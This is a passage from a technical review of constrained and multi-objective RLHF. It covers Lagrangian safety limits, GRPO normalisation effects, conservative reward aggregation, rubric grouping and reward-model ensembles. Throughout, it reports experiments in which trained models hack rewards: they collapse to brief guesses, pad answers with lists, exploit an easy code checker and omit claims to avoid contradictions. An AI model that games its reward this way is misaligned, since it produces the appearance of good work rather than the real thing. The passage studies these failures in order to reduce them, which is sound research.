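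The theoretical guarantees are only partly reassuring because they apply to the average of the policies over training, not to the final one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that developers cannot average a large model's parameters in this way. It replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. This removes the lag, but the developer has to choose the size of the penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead modifies the updates so that the final policy converges.

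### Limits on harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, applies a limit to harmful responses. It trains a reward model on judgements of which response is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

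Here $r$ is the helpfulness score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $c$ is its cost, $\tau$ is the limit, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Safe RLHF uses PPO with a learned multiplier. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes this as more complex and less stable than ordinary training with human feedback, because the model and the multiplier have to change together. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu et al., 2024) proposes a related method that uses a mixture of judges.

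A limit on the average cost is a serious weakness for safety because harmless responses can offset very harmful ones. If the limit is zero, 90 harmless responses with a cost of −1 can offset ten very harmful ones with a cost of 9. A later method, HC-RLHF, therefore replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and another, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) describes a related problem in control systems. A single multiplier reacts to the average violation in a batch, so it doesn't show which samples broke the limit or by how much.

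Developers can also make safety the objective and set a minimum helpfulness score. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) tested this on a safety dataset with two candidate responses per prompt. The starting policy's helpfulness score was 0.239 below the minimum. After training, the shortfall was 0.0006 on the 74,000 training examples and zero on 7,000 test examples, while the safety score on the training examples rose from −1.90 to −1.60. Both scores come from learned reward models, so these results do not show that people would find the chosen responses safer or more helpful.

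### How GRPO distorts the multipliers

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO interferes with constrained training when it standardises a combined reward. They subtract a cost for each rule that a response breaks. The total is $S = \lambda_R R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$, where $R$ is the main reward and $C_k$ is 1 if the response breaks rule $k$. After standardisation, the effective weight on rule $k$ is

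$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\sigma_{C_k}$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the cost and of the total within the group. The effective weight therefore changes from group to group. Changing one multiplier also changes $\sigma_S$, and with it the effective weights of the main reward and all the other rules.

If all eight responses in a group earn the same main reward and one of them breaks a rule, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −2.65 whether the multiplier is 0.05 or 0.9. If no response breaks a rule, the main reward has its full effect even when its weight is close to zero. The same cancellation undermines small fixed weights, but it matters more here because constrained training relies on the multipliers to enforce the limits.

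Girgis and colleagues' solution is to standardise each term separately before applying the multipliers, as GDPO does with its weights. The response that breaks the rule then has an advantage of −0.13 with a multiplier of 0.05 and −2.38 with a multiplier of 0.9. They acknowledge that this does not exactly optimise the original Lagrangian, because standardisation still changes the relative scale of the terms.

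They first tested both versions in a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while limiting how often it stepped on lava or ran low on battery. The limit was 1% for each. Standardising the combined reward pushed both rates to almost zero even though the multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the rates rose towards the limit, and results varied less across five random seeds.

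The second test used a driving benchmark and a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The main reward covered properties such as progress and comfort. The constrained runs also had three rules, each with a target of 99% compliance: cause no collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. The table gives results on real test scenes.

| Training | Stayed on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
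|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| GRPO, equal weights, combined standardisation | 62.5% | 0.968 | 0.445 |
| GRPO, equal weights, separate standardisation | 66.1% | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| GRPO, tuned weights, separate standardisation | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined standardisation | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate standardisation | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
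| Constrained PPO | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

With fixed weights, the model made more progress but left the drivable area more often, and its overall score fell. Constraints reversed these effects. With combined standardisation, the multiplier for staying on the drivable area nearly reached its maximum, but compliance stayed below the target while progress kept improving. Cancellation could explain this, because groups where every plan obeys the rules would still push the model strongly towards more progress.

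Even the best constrained GRPO model missed all three targets on these scenes. It avoided causing collisions in 95.7% of cases and drove in the right direction in 98.9%. On harder, synthetic scenes, compliance with the three rules ranged from 83.0% to 89.7%. Developers can enforce a limit only on the cases in training, so the model may break it more often elsewhere.

The third test used three Qwen2.5 models and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The objective was brevity, and the limits applied to correctness, format and giving a whole number as the answer. Each cell shows accuracy and average length in tokens.

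| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 60.4%, 347 | 64.2%, 753 | 89.1%, 328 |
| GDPO | 62.9%, 297 | 77.0%, 330 | 76.8%, 127 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined standardisation | 64.0%, 247 | 75.1%, 335 | 73.1%, 120 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate standardisation | 71.2%, 293 | 80.2%, 350 | 88.7%, 257 |

For the 7B model, constrained GRPO with separate standardisation was 11.9 points more accurate than GDPO, but its answers were twice as long. For the 1.5B model, it was 8.3 points more accurate at about the same length, so the gain in accuracy did not always require longer answers. The comparison includes no model trained on correctness alone and only one GDPO result for each size. GDPO with more weight on correctness might have closed some of the gap.

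### A minimum for the wrong reward

Li and colleagues tested their own version of Moskovitz and colleagues' method, with very different results. The training reward was $R_P + \nu R_A$, and the multiplier $\nu$ rose whenever fewer than half of the responses earned the auxiliary reward. The table gives pass@4 at the end of training.

| Auxiliary reward | 1.7B, correctness only | 1.7B, constrained | 4B, correctness only | 4B, constrained |
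|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 0.481 | 0.140 | 0.634 | 0.222 |
| Negative answer | 0.481 | 0.035 | 0.634 | 0.040 |

With the brevity reward, responses shrank to nine tokens, as they did with the plain sum. The multiplier could do little to stop this. It started at 0.5 with a step size of 0.05, so even if every response was brief, it fell by only 0.025 per update and needed at least 20 updates to reach zero. Until then, GRPO cancelled out the multiplier in every group without a correct answer, which left the push towards brevity at full strength.

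Removing a harmful reward can come too late. The model then trained on correctness alone for the rest of the run but did not recover, probably because it had already stopped attempting the task.

On the Llama models, the constrained runs with the brevity reward kept accuracy above 0.6, compared with 0.766 for correctness alone. Training on the plain sum reduced Llama-3.2-3B to bare guesses. The multiplier may therefore have reached zero in time to help that model, but the difference could also be due to chance. With the negative-answer reward, both Llama models collapsed, with a pass@4 of 0.100 for the 3B model and 0.089 for the 8B model.

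These runs are a reasonable test of setting a minimum for an auxiliary reward, but they don't test the original method, because Moskovitz and colleagues measured where each reward stopped being useful, while Li and colleagues set the threshold at 50% in every case. Since only about 5% of the right answers are negative, a model that gives negative answers at least 50% of the time must get at least about 45% of its answers wrong.

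The original method also pulls the model back towards its starting point once it meets the limits, and ξ-PPO can give a reward a negative weight if that reward goes too high. Li and colleagues' version had no KL penalty, and its multiplier could not fall below zero, so nothing discouraged the model from going far beyond the 50% minimum. But a KL penalty might not have been enough, since a light one did not prevent collapse when they added it to the plain sum of rewards.

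On GSM8K, Girgis and colleagues set a minimum for correctness and made brevity the objective. Li and colleagues did not test this arrangement, which would make an unreachable threshold less harmful. With correctness as the only reward, the 1.7B model reached 31% accuracy, so it would probably never meet a 50% minimum. The multiplier on correctness would keep rising until training was close to using correctness alone. A threshold that is too low is riskier. The 4B model can reach 50% accuracy, but with a 30% minimum, training could sacrifice up to 20 points of accuracy for shorter answers without breaking the limit.

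## Does it help to reward only responses that do well on everything?

A limit on average accuracy still allows many individual responses to be wrong. Conservative combination judges each response separately and gives it a high overall reward only if it does well on every reward channel. Such rules did better than plain sums in experiments with learned reward models and with rubrics. But when Li and colleagues combined 0-or-1 rewards for correctness and brevity in their Qwen models, using the lower of the two rewards protected correctness no better than adding them.

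### Three rules and three responses

The main rules are the minimum, the product and the log-sigmoid sum:

$$R_{\min} = \min(r_1, \dots, r_K) \qquad R_{\text{prod}} = r_1 \times \dots \times r_K \qquad R_{\text{LS}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response that is just good enough on channel $i$. If every reward is 0 or 1, the minimum and the product are identical, because both equal 1 when the response earns every reward and 0 otherwise. The product doesn't make sense for negative scores, because two negative scores multiply to a positive one.

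Suppose two reward models score three responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reference is 0 on both.

| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Sum | Minimum | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | **1** | −0.63 |
| B | 6 | −1 | **5** | −1 | −1.32 |
| C | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | **−0.52** |

Each rule ranks a different response first. The sum ranks B first, although B falls below the standard for harmlessness. The minimum ranks A first, and C's much greater helpfulness doesn't count. Under the log-sigmoid sum, that extra helpfulness partly counts, which is enough to outweigh C's slightly lower score for harmlessness and put it first.

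### Why the log-sigmoid sum acts like "and"

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives the log-sigmoid sum from the Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use to learn from pairs of responses. In this model, the chance that a rater prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores. If "good" means that a rater would prefer the response to a reference response, then $\sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that it is good on channel $i$. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that it is good on every channel, which is 53% for A, 27% for B and 59% for C. The logarithm of that product is the log-sigmoid sum.

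The logarithm suits training with a KL penalty because the ideal policy for a reward $u$ and a penalty of strength $\gamma$ multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{u/\gamma}$, which undoes the logarithm. With $\gamma = 1$, this policy is equivalent to sampling from the original model and keeping only responses that are good on every channel.

In Wang and colleagues' example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both properties, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The plain sums of their raw scores are equal. The chance of being good on both properties is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so the transformed sum favours the first, more balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

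The transformation also limits overoptimisation, even with a single reward. If a response's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, training on the raw reward makes the model ten times as likely to produce it, while training on the transformed reward makes it only 1.01 times as likely. A reward model probably can't measure such a small improvement reliably, so there is little reason to reinforce it heavily.

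Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given response, judgements on different channels are independent. This assumption fails if two channels measure nearly the same thing. If a response has a 70% chance of being good on each, multiplying gives a 49% chance of being good on both, when the true chance is close to 70%. Overlapping channels therefore count twice here too.

### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

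Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. Each property had its own reward model with 220 million parameters, trained on half of a dataset of about 43,000 human comparisons. They ran PPO for 20,000 steps at several strengths of the KL penalty. For comparison, they trained on weighted sums of the raw rewards with nine different weights and reported the best, which put 0.6 on helpfulness. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties.

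The log-sigmoid sum produced more wins than the weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. Close to the starting model, where there was little overoptimisation, the advantage came mainly from better balance between the two properties. Further away, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap widened. At a KL divergence of about 14, responses from the model trained with the log-sigmoid sum usually scored similarly on both properties, while those from the model trained with the weighted sum often scored high on one and low on the other. The log-sigmoid sum also did better in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses, so the benefit doesn't depend on PPO.

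Some of the gain did not come from combining rewards, because the transformation also helped when the model was trained on one reward at a time. It also reduced shortcuts such as writing answers as lists or telling people to consult a therapist or lawyer. The larger reward model learned from the same comparison data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. In the single-reward tests, a separate language model acting as judge also favoured the transformation.

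The results depend on the reference scores. In a test on helpfulness, a reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than the raw reward, because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable between prompts. Wang and colleagues instead estimated what the starting model would score on each prompt, and used the 75th percentile of those scores as the helpfulness reference in the combined PPO runs. A lower reference makes a reward level off sooner and shifts training towards the other reward, so choosing references is another way of weighting the rewards.

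Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a similar idea on a model with 2 billion parameters. They doubled the harmlessness score when it was below a threshold, took a logarithm when it was above, and added the unchanged helpfulness score. Excluding ties, a model judge preferred the resulting model to one trained on a plain sum 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness. When they stopped doubling the low scores, helpfulness fell sharply because the model became evasive. This is hard to explain, since a milder penalty for harm should make a model less evasive.

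### When few responses earn both rewards

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the minimum of the two rewards was 1 if a response earned both and 0 otherwise. The table shows pass@4 at the end of training.

| Auxiliary reward | 1.7B, correctness only | 1.7B, sum | 1.7B, minimum | 4B, correctness only | 4B, sum | 4B, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 0.481 | 0.138 | 0.142 | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.219 |
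| Negative answer | 0.481 | 0.026 | 0.387 | 0.634 | 0.041 | 0.051 |

Their theorem doesn't cover the minimum, because it applies only to rules that give a higher score for earning one reward than for earning none. In the three-action model, a guess and a real attempt earn both rewards equally often, so under the minimum neither has an advantage, and whichever is more common at the start takes over. The theory therefore doesn't predict a collapse from every starting point, but with the brevity reward both language models still ended up writing nine-token guesses.

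One reason is that the minimum gives almost no signal early on. Before training, only 0.6% of the 1.7B model's responses and 0.3% of the 4B model's were both correct and brief. At those rates, at least 95% of groups of eight responses would contain no rewarded response and have no effect on training. A long correct solution gets no reward, so training doesn't help the model learn to solve problems before it learns to solve them briefly.

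Guesses are also more likely than long solutions to earn the reward, which requires a response to be both correct and brief, because a bare guess is always brief and sometimes right. The 4B model met both requirements in 11.8% of its responses after training on correctness alone, and in 20.5% after training on the minimum. For the 1.7B model, the figures were 4.3% and 12.5%.

Guessing was not the best available policy, though. Li and colleagues' method, which also rewards long correct answers, raised the share of correct and brief responses to 16.4% for the 1.7B model and 33.2% for the 4B model. Those models would have scored higher on the minimum than the guessing ones, but training on the minimum did not produce them.

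When one of the rewards is for negative answers, taking the minimum gives credit for correct answers only on the roughly 5% of problems where the right answer is negative. On all the other problems, every response scores 0, so nothing discourages a negative answer. The 1.7B model learned from the 5% and kept a pass@4 of 0.387, but the 4B model ended up giving negative answers 76% of the time. It isn't clear why the 4B model developed this habit and the 1.7B model didn't. Both Llama models also developed it, with negative answers in 95% of the 3B model's responses and 82% of the 8B model's.

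Rewarding the minimum worked better with brevity on the Llama models. Both reasoned within the 128-token limit and kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.766 when the reward was correctness alone. The plain sum reduced the 3B model to bare guesses. The Llama models answered about half of their easier problems correctly before training, so they probably produced correct, brief responses to learn from much sooner.

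A log-sigmoid sum cannot solve the problem when rewards are 0 or 1. In Li and colleagues' version, responses that earn none, one or both of the rewards score −4.25, −2.25 and −0.25. These scores are evenly spaced, as are the plain sum's 0, 1 and 2, so GRPO gives the same advantages for both. With the brevity reward, accuracy ended at 12.5% for the 1.7B model and 20.0% for the 4B model, close to the plain sum's 11.9% and 20.7%.

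An all-or-nothing reward should work better when most correct answers can easily meet the other requirements. *LANG* (2026) uses one to train multilingual reasoning, where a response must have the right answer, use the language of the question and follow the required format. A model can meet the last two requirements without giving up any reasoning, so the main difficulty is still getting the answer right.

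### Requiring everything within a group

If a response had to satisfy all thirty criteria in a rubric, it would almost never earn a reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore sorts the criteria into two to five groups, multiplies the scores within each group and adds the results. Its method, ProRubric, also specifies a failure for each group, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

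If the criteria are independent, the reward gained by improving on one is proportional to the chance that the response meets the others in its group. In a group of four, that chance is 73% if the model meets each of the other three 90% of the time, but only 3% if it meets each 30% of the time. Smaller groups therefore give more signal, but they leave more room for success in one group to make up for failure in another.

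The experiments trained Qwen3 models on medical questions. Coverage measures how much of a detailed rubric the answer satisfies, and appropriateness measures whether it meets separate criteria written by physicians. A model judge scored both. For the 4B model, the results were:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
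| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The 8B model scored 45.8 on appropriateness with ProRubric and 29.5 with the weighted sum. ProRubric reduced the damage, but the 4B model still scored well below its starting point on appropriateness.

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered only about a third of the appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. Having the judge score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40%, so much of the benefit may come from no longer adding up separate criteria, whether or not a response must meet them all. Shortening answers by 42% recovered almost nothing.

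A test on the untrained model's answers helps explain why grouping alone was not enough. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped score by 0.3. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the weighted sum by 0.9 and the grouped score by 0.8, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. Many answers had probably already failed the relevant group, so they had no credit left to lose. With ProRubric, the deletion lowered the score by 2.2 points.

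*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes only the essential criteria strict. It sets the weighted sum to 0 if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the reward from a program checker by the reward from a discriminator trained on human demonstrations. Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them made little difference in bug fixing but a large difference in a programming task where the checker was easy to exploit. The discriminator could detect the cheating, so multiplying removed the whole reward, while adding still rewarded responses that exploited the checker.

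### Conflicting objectives and different scales

When two objectives conflict, rewarding only the lower of the two scores can sacrifice a lot on one objective for a tiny gain on the other. For example, a response with scores of 0.50 and 0.50 beats one with scores of 0.49 and 0.95. If both rewards are either 0 or 1 and no response can earn both, every response scores 0 and the model learns nothing, even about the primary reward.

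Some methods avoid this by taking the minimum of the average rewards instead of averaging each response's minimum. *Projection Optimization* (2025) includes this rule as the limiting case of a family of aggregation rules. If half of a model's responses are long and correct and half are short and wrong, each reward averages 0.5, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5, although no response earns both rewards. This gives a training signal where the response-level minimum gives none, but it can also reward a model for guessing half the time. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies a worst-case rule while the model writes, without retraining it. In tests with up to ten objectives, this method had better worst-case rewards and win rates than the alternatives tested.

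Taking the minimum also requires the scores to be on a common scale. Reward models that estimate the same quantity can share one fairly naturally, but helpfulness and brevity have no common unit. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and harmlessness from 0 to 1, a response with scores of 2 and 0.9 has a minimum of 0.9, and making it more helpful does not raise that minimum. The reward with the larger scale may therefore have no influence on the minimum, although it tends to dominate a plain sum.

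Standardising each channel within the group first doesn't reliably fix this. Take two groups of eight responses, scored 0 or 1 for correctness and brevity. On an easy problem, six responses are long and correct, one is a short wrong guess and one is long and wrong. On a hard problem, one is long and correct, six are short wrong guesses and one is long and wrong. Without standardisation, the minimum is 0 for all of them. With it, the minimum becomes:

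| Response | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | −0.38 | −1.73 |
| Short and wrong | −1.73 | −0.38 |
| Long and wrong | −1.73 | −1.73 |

Responses score lowest when they miss a reward that most of the group earned. This favours correct answers on the easy problem and guesses on the hard one.

Even accurate labels may not put criteria on a good common scale. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) rescaled a judge's scores so that responses averaged 1 on criteria they truly satisfied and 0 on those they did not. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset, partly because rescaling magnified the noise on criteria that the judge could barely distinguish. Fan and colleagues added the scores, which lets some errors cancel. Taking the minimum would probably be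 more sensitive to this noise, because one mistakenly low score can determine the whole reward.

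## Do ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking?

A learned reward model sometimes gives a bad response a high score, and no rule for combining channels can correct that. An ensemble scores each response with several reward models that estimate the same quantity, which catches errors that only some of them make. Ensembles reduced or delayed reward hacking in most experiments but rarely stopped it, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Ensembles improve only the scores within a channel, so they don't help when accurate channels are badly combined.

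### Three ways to combine the scores

Reward models that differ only in their random seeds give similar scores to responses like those in their training data. The data provides little information about very unusual responses, so the models' scores for these can differ widely. Disagreement is therefore a sign that a score may be wrong, and the training reward can include a penalty for disagreement.

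Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules. If $M$ models give a response the scores $r_1$ to $r_M$, with mean $\bar r$, the rules are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r \qquad R_{\min} = \min(r_1, \dots, r_M) \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(r_m - \bar r)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for disagreement. The minimum also appeared as a way to combine different channels, but here it compares several estimates of one channel.

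Suppose three models score three responses, and $\lambda$ is 0.5.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sound answer | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 | 2 |
| B, an off-topic answer | 4.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 2.33 | −1.0 | −0.44 | −1 |
| C, a long list with little content | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 | 0 |

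The mean ranks B above A, because two high scores outweigh the third model's low one. The minimum and the variance penalty both rank A above B. But all three rules rank C first. The models disagree even less about C than about A, so the penalty barely changes C's score.

Both conservative rules have drawbacks. Taking the minimum also rejects a good response if a single model wrongly gives it a low score. The variance penalty depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a developer who changes the reward models may have to choose $\lambda$ again.

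Another problem is that training on pairs of responses fixes only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so all of a model's scores for that prompt can be offset by a constant that differs from model to model. If one model's constant is far below the others', its score is always the lowest, and an ensemble that uses the minimum score is no better than that single model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

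### Early success with artificial labels

Coste and colleagues used the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues. They labelled pairs of responses with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, then used these labels to train smaller reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data, differing only in the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer.

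With the 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-n sampling, all three rules ended with higher gold scores than single reward models on average. The improvement was about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Coste and colleagues tested up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The gold score never fell under the minimum or the variance penalty as the number of responses grew, but it did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy.

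Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which held back performance considerably. The ensemble therefore helped mainly by letting the policy move further from its starting point before quality fell.

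Training on the mean reward moved the policy towards responses that some ensemble members overrated. The variance penalty is meant to limit this, and measurements of disagreement between members suggest that it does. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew by about 2.5 times during training on the mean, but by only about 20% during training with the penalty. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, while a fifth member added little.

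This design favours ensembles, though. Random label flips don't consistently favour any kind of response, so much of the error they cause is likely to vary between models. Human raters make systematic errors, such as preferring long or confident answers, and every model trained on their labels can learn those preferences.

### Mistakes that every member makes

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), varying only the random seed within each size. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, with a different seed each time. This let them compare fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members all start from the same pretrained model, with pretraining ensembles, whose five members each start from a different one.

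The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On summarising Reddit posts, for example, the largest averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed about which response was best. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 40% if they did not.

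Pretraining ensembles gave the best results in best-of-n sampling. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen response beat one from the original model. These are the results for the largest reward models, with the mean as the ensemble rule:

| Task | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful conversation, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

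The differences were much larger under PPO with small reward models and a weak KL penalty. The next table gives the larger reward model's score in the conversation task when the smallest models provided the training reward, again with the mean.

| KL penalty | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
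| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Weakening the penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score in every column, so even the pretraining ensemble reduced reward hacking without preventing it. With the largest reward models, scores for both kinds of ensemble kept rising as the penalty fell to 0.01. But the model used to judge these comparisons was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on that data, showed more reward hacking.

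The rule for combining rewards mattered less than which reward models were in the ensemble. Taking the mean usually worked best or nearly best, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the other rules. This differs from the results of Coste and colleagues, where the conservative rules did best. Penalising disagreement can't help much if the reward models all give high scores to the responses that exploit them.

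Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the responses that every ensemble member had rewarded. In the conversation task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of responses after PPO with the pretraining ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. In a third task, which rewarded news summaries for agreeing with the article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer claims is less likely to contradict the article, so every member gave these summaries high scores.

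Their explanation is that an ensemble represents uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in its training data, but underestimates uncertainty far from that data. PPO can move the policy into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as they do for response C.

### One model instead of several

Both studies used models that are now small and old, and later work tried to get the benefits of an ensemble with less compute. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from one pretrained model, varying settings such as the learning rate and the order of the data, and then averages their parameters. This produces a single network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with one ordinary reward model. Averaging works because networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay similar enough to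 combine in this way. When Ramé and colleagues combined two of them in any proportion, the resulting model was at least as accurate as the average of the two models' accuracies, weighted in the same proportion.

In a summarisation task, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time, according to a model used as a proxy for human preference. Averaging more models, up to ten, raised peak quality and delayed the later decline. But WARM's members must share a pretrained model, which rules out the kind of diversity that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues recover some diversity by starting the members from different checkpoints of an earlier fine-tuning run.

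Ramé and colleagues also argue that averaging reward models' scores doesn't reduce the effect of wrong labels, because each model memorises them, while averaging the models' parameters keeps mainly what they have in common. Coste and colleagues' 75% improvement with noisy labels seems to contradict the claim about scores. Both may be right, because models that memorise particular wrong labels can still score new responses better as an ensemble.

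In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the diversity of an ensemble into one network. They copy some of its layers into eight parallel versions, called experts. One expert processes every input with a fixed weight of 0.75, and a router chooses which of the other seven also process it. They train the network on preference data, then merge the experts into layers of the original size.

With a language model of 1.1 billion parameters, PPO on the merged reward model generally reached higher gold scores than PPO on WARM or on four-member ensembles. Its gold score still declined after peaking but stayed well above that of PPO on an ordinary reward model. Direct comparisons of responses showed smaller differences. The best version won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean of an ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. A version that used four of the seven optional experts at a time during training, instead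 of six, lost to the mean more often than it won.

The baselines in this study may also have been weak. In a separate test on helpfulness conversations, the ordinary reward model picked the preferred response 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. Eisenstein and colleagues' smallest reward models reached 66.7% on similar data, with about a fifth as many parameters.

### How many independent judges are in a panel?

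*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) partly justifies averaging reward models. It proves that gains from training carry over to the gold reward if the training reward is close enough to the gold reward on the base model's responses. It also derives how quickly an average of reward models approaches the gold reward. But averaging can only remove errors that cancel, so the models' errors must differ.

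Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much correlated errors reduce the benefit. If each of $J$ judges has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}} \qquad\text{where}\qquad J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

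$J_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent judges that would do as well as a given panel. In a test with evaluator models from three families, a panel of four had a $J_{\text{eff}}$ of about 1.5. If the judges' errors are equally large, this implies a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.56 between them. At that correlation, $J_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/\rho$, or about 1.8, however many judges are added. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Afrin and Shihab cite, measures the same problem in panels of language models.

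The figure of 1.5 may be too low. Afrin and Shihab measured each judge's error against another model's score, and they prove that noise in such a reference score looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges.

They also prove that the reward models' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Response C's scores of about 3 could mean that its true reward is 3, or that its true reward is 0 and all the models overrate it by 3. The scores and the disagreement between models are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a known answer or a careful human check.

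Stronger optimisation can cancel out the benefit of a panel. Suppose a developer keeps the highest-scoring of $K$ responses. Apart from any constant error on the prompt, Afrin and Shihab's bound on how much the panel overrates that response is proportional to $\sqrt{\text{Var}(\bar e)\,\log K}$, where $\bar e$ is the panel's average error. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.56, replacing one judge with an unlimited panel lowers this bound by about a quarter. Choosing from 63 responses instead of 10 cancels that reduction.

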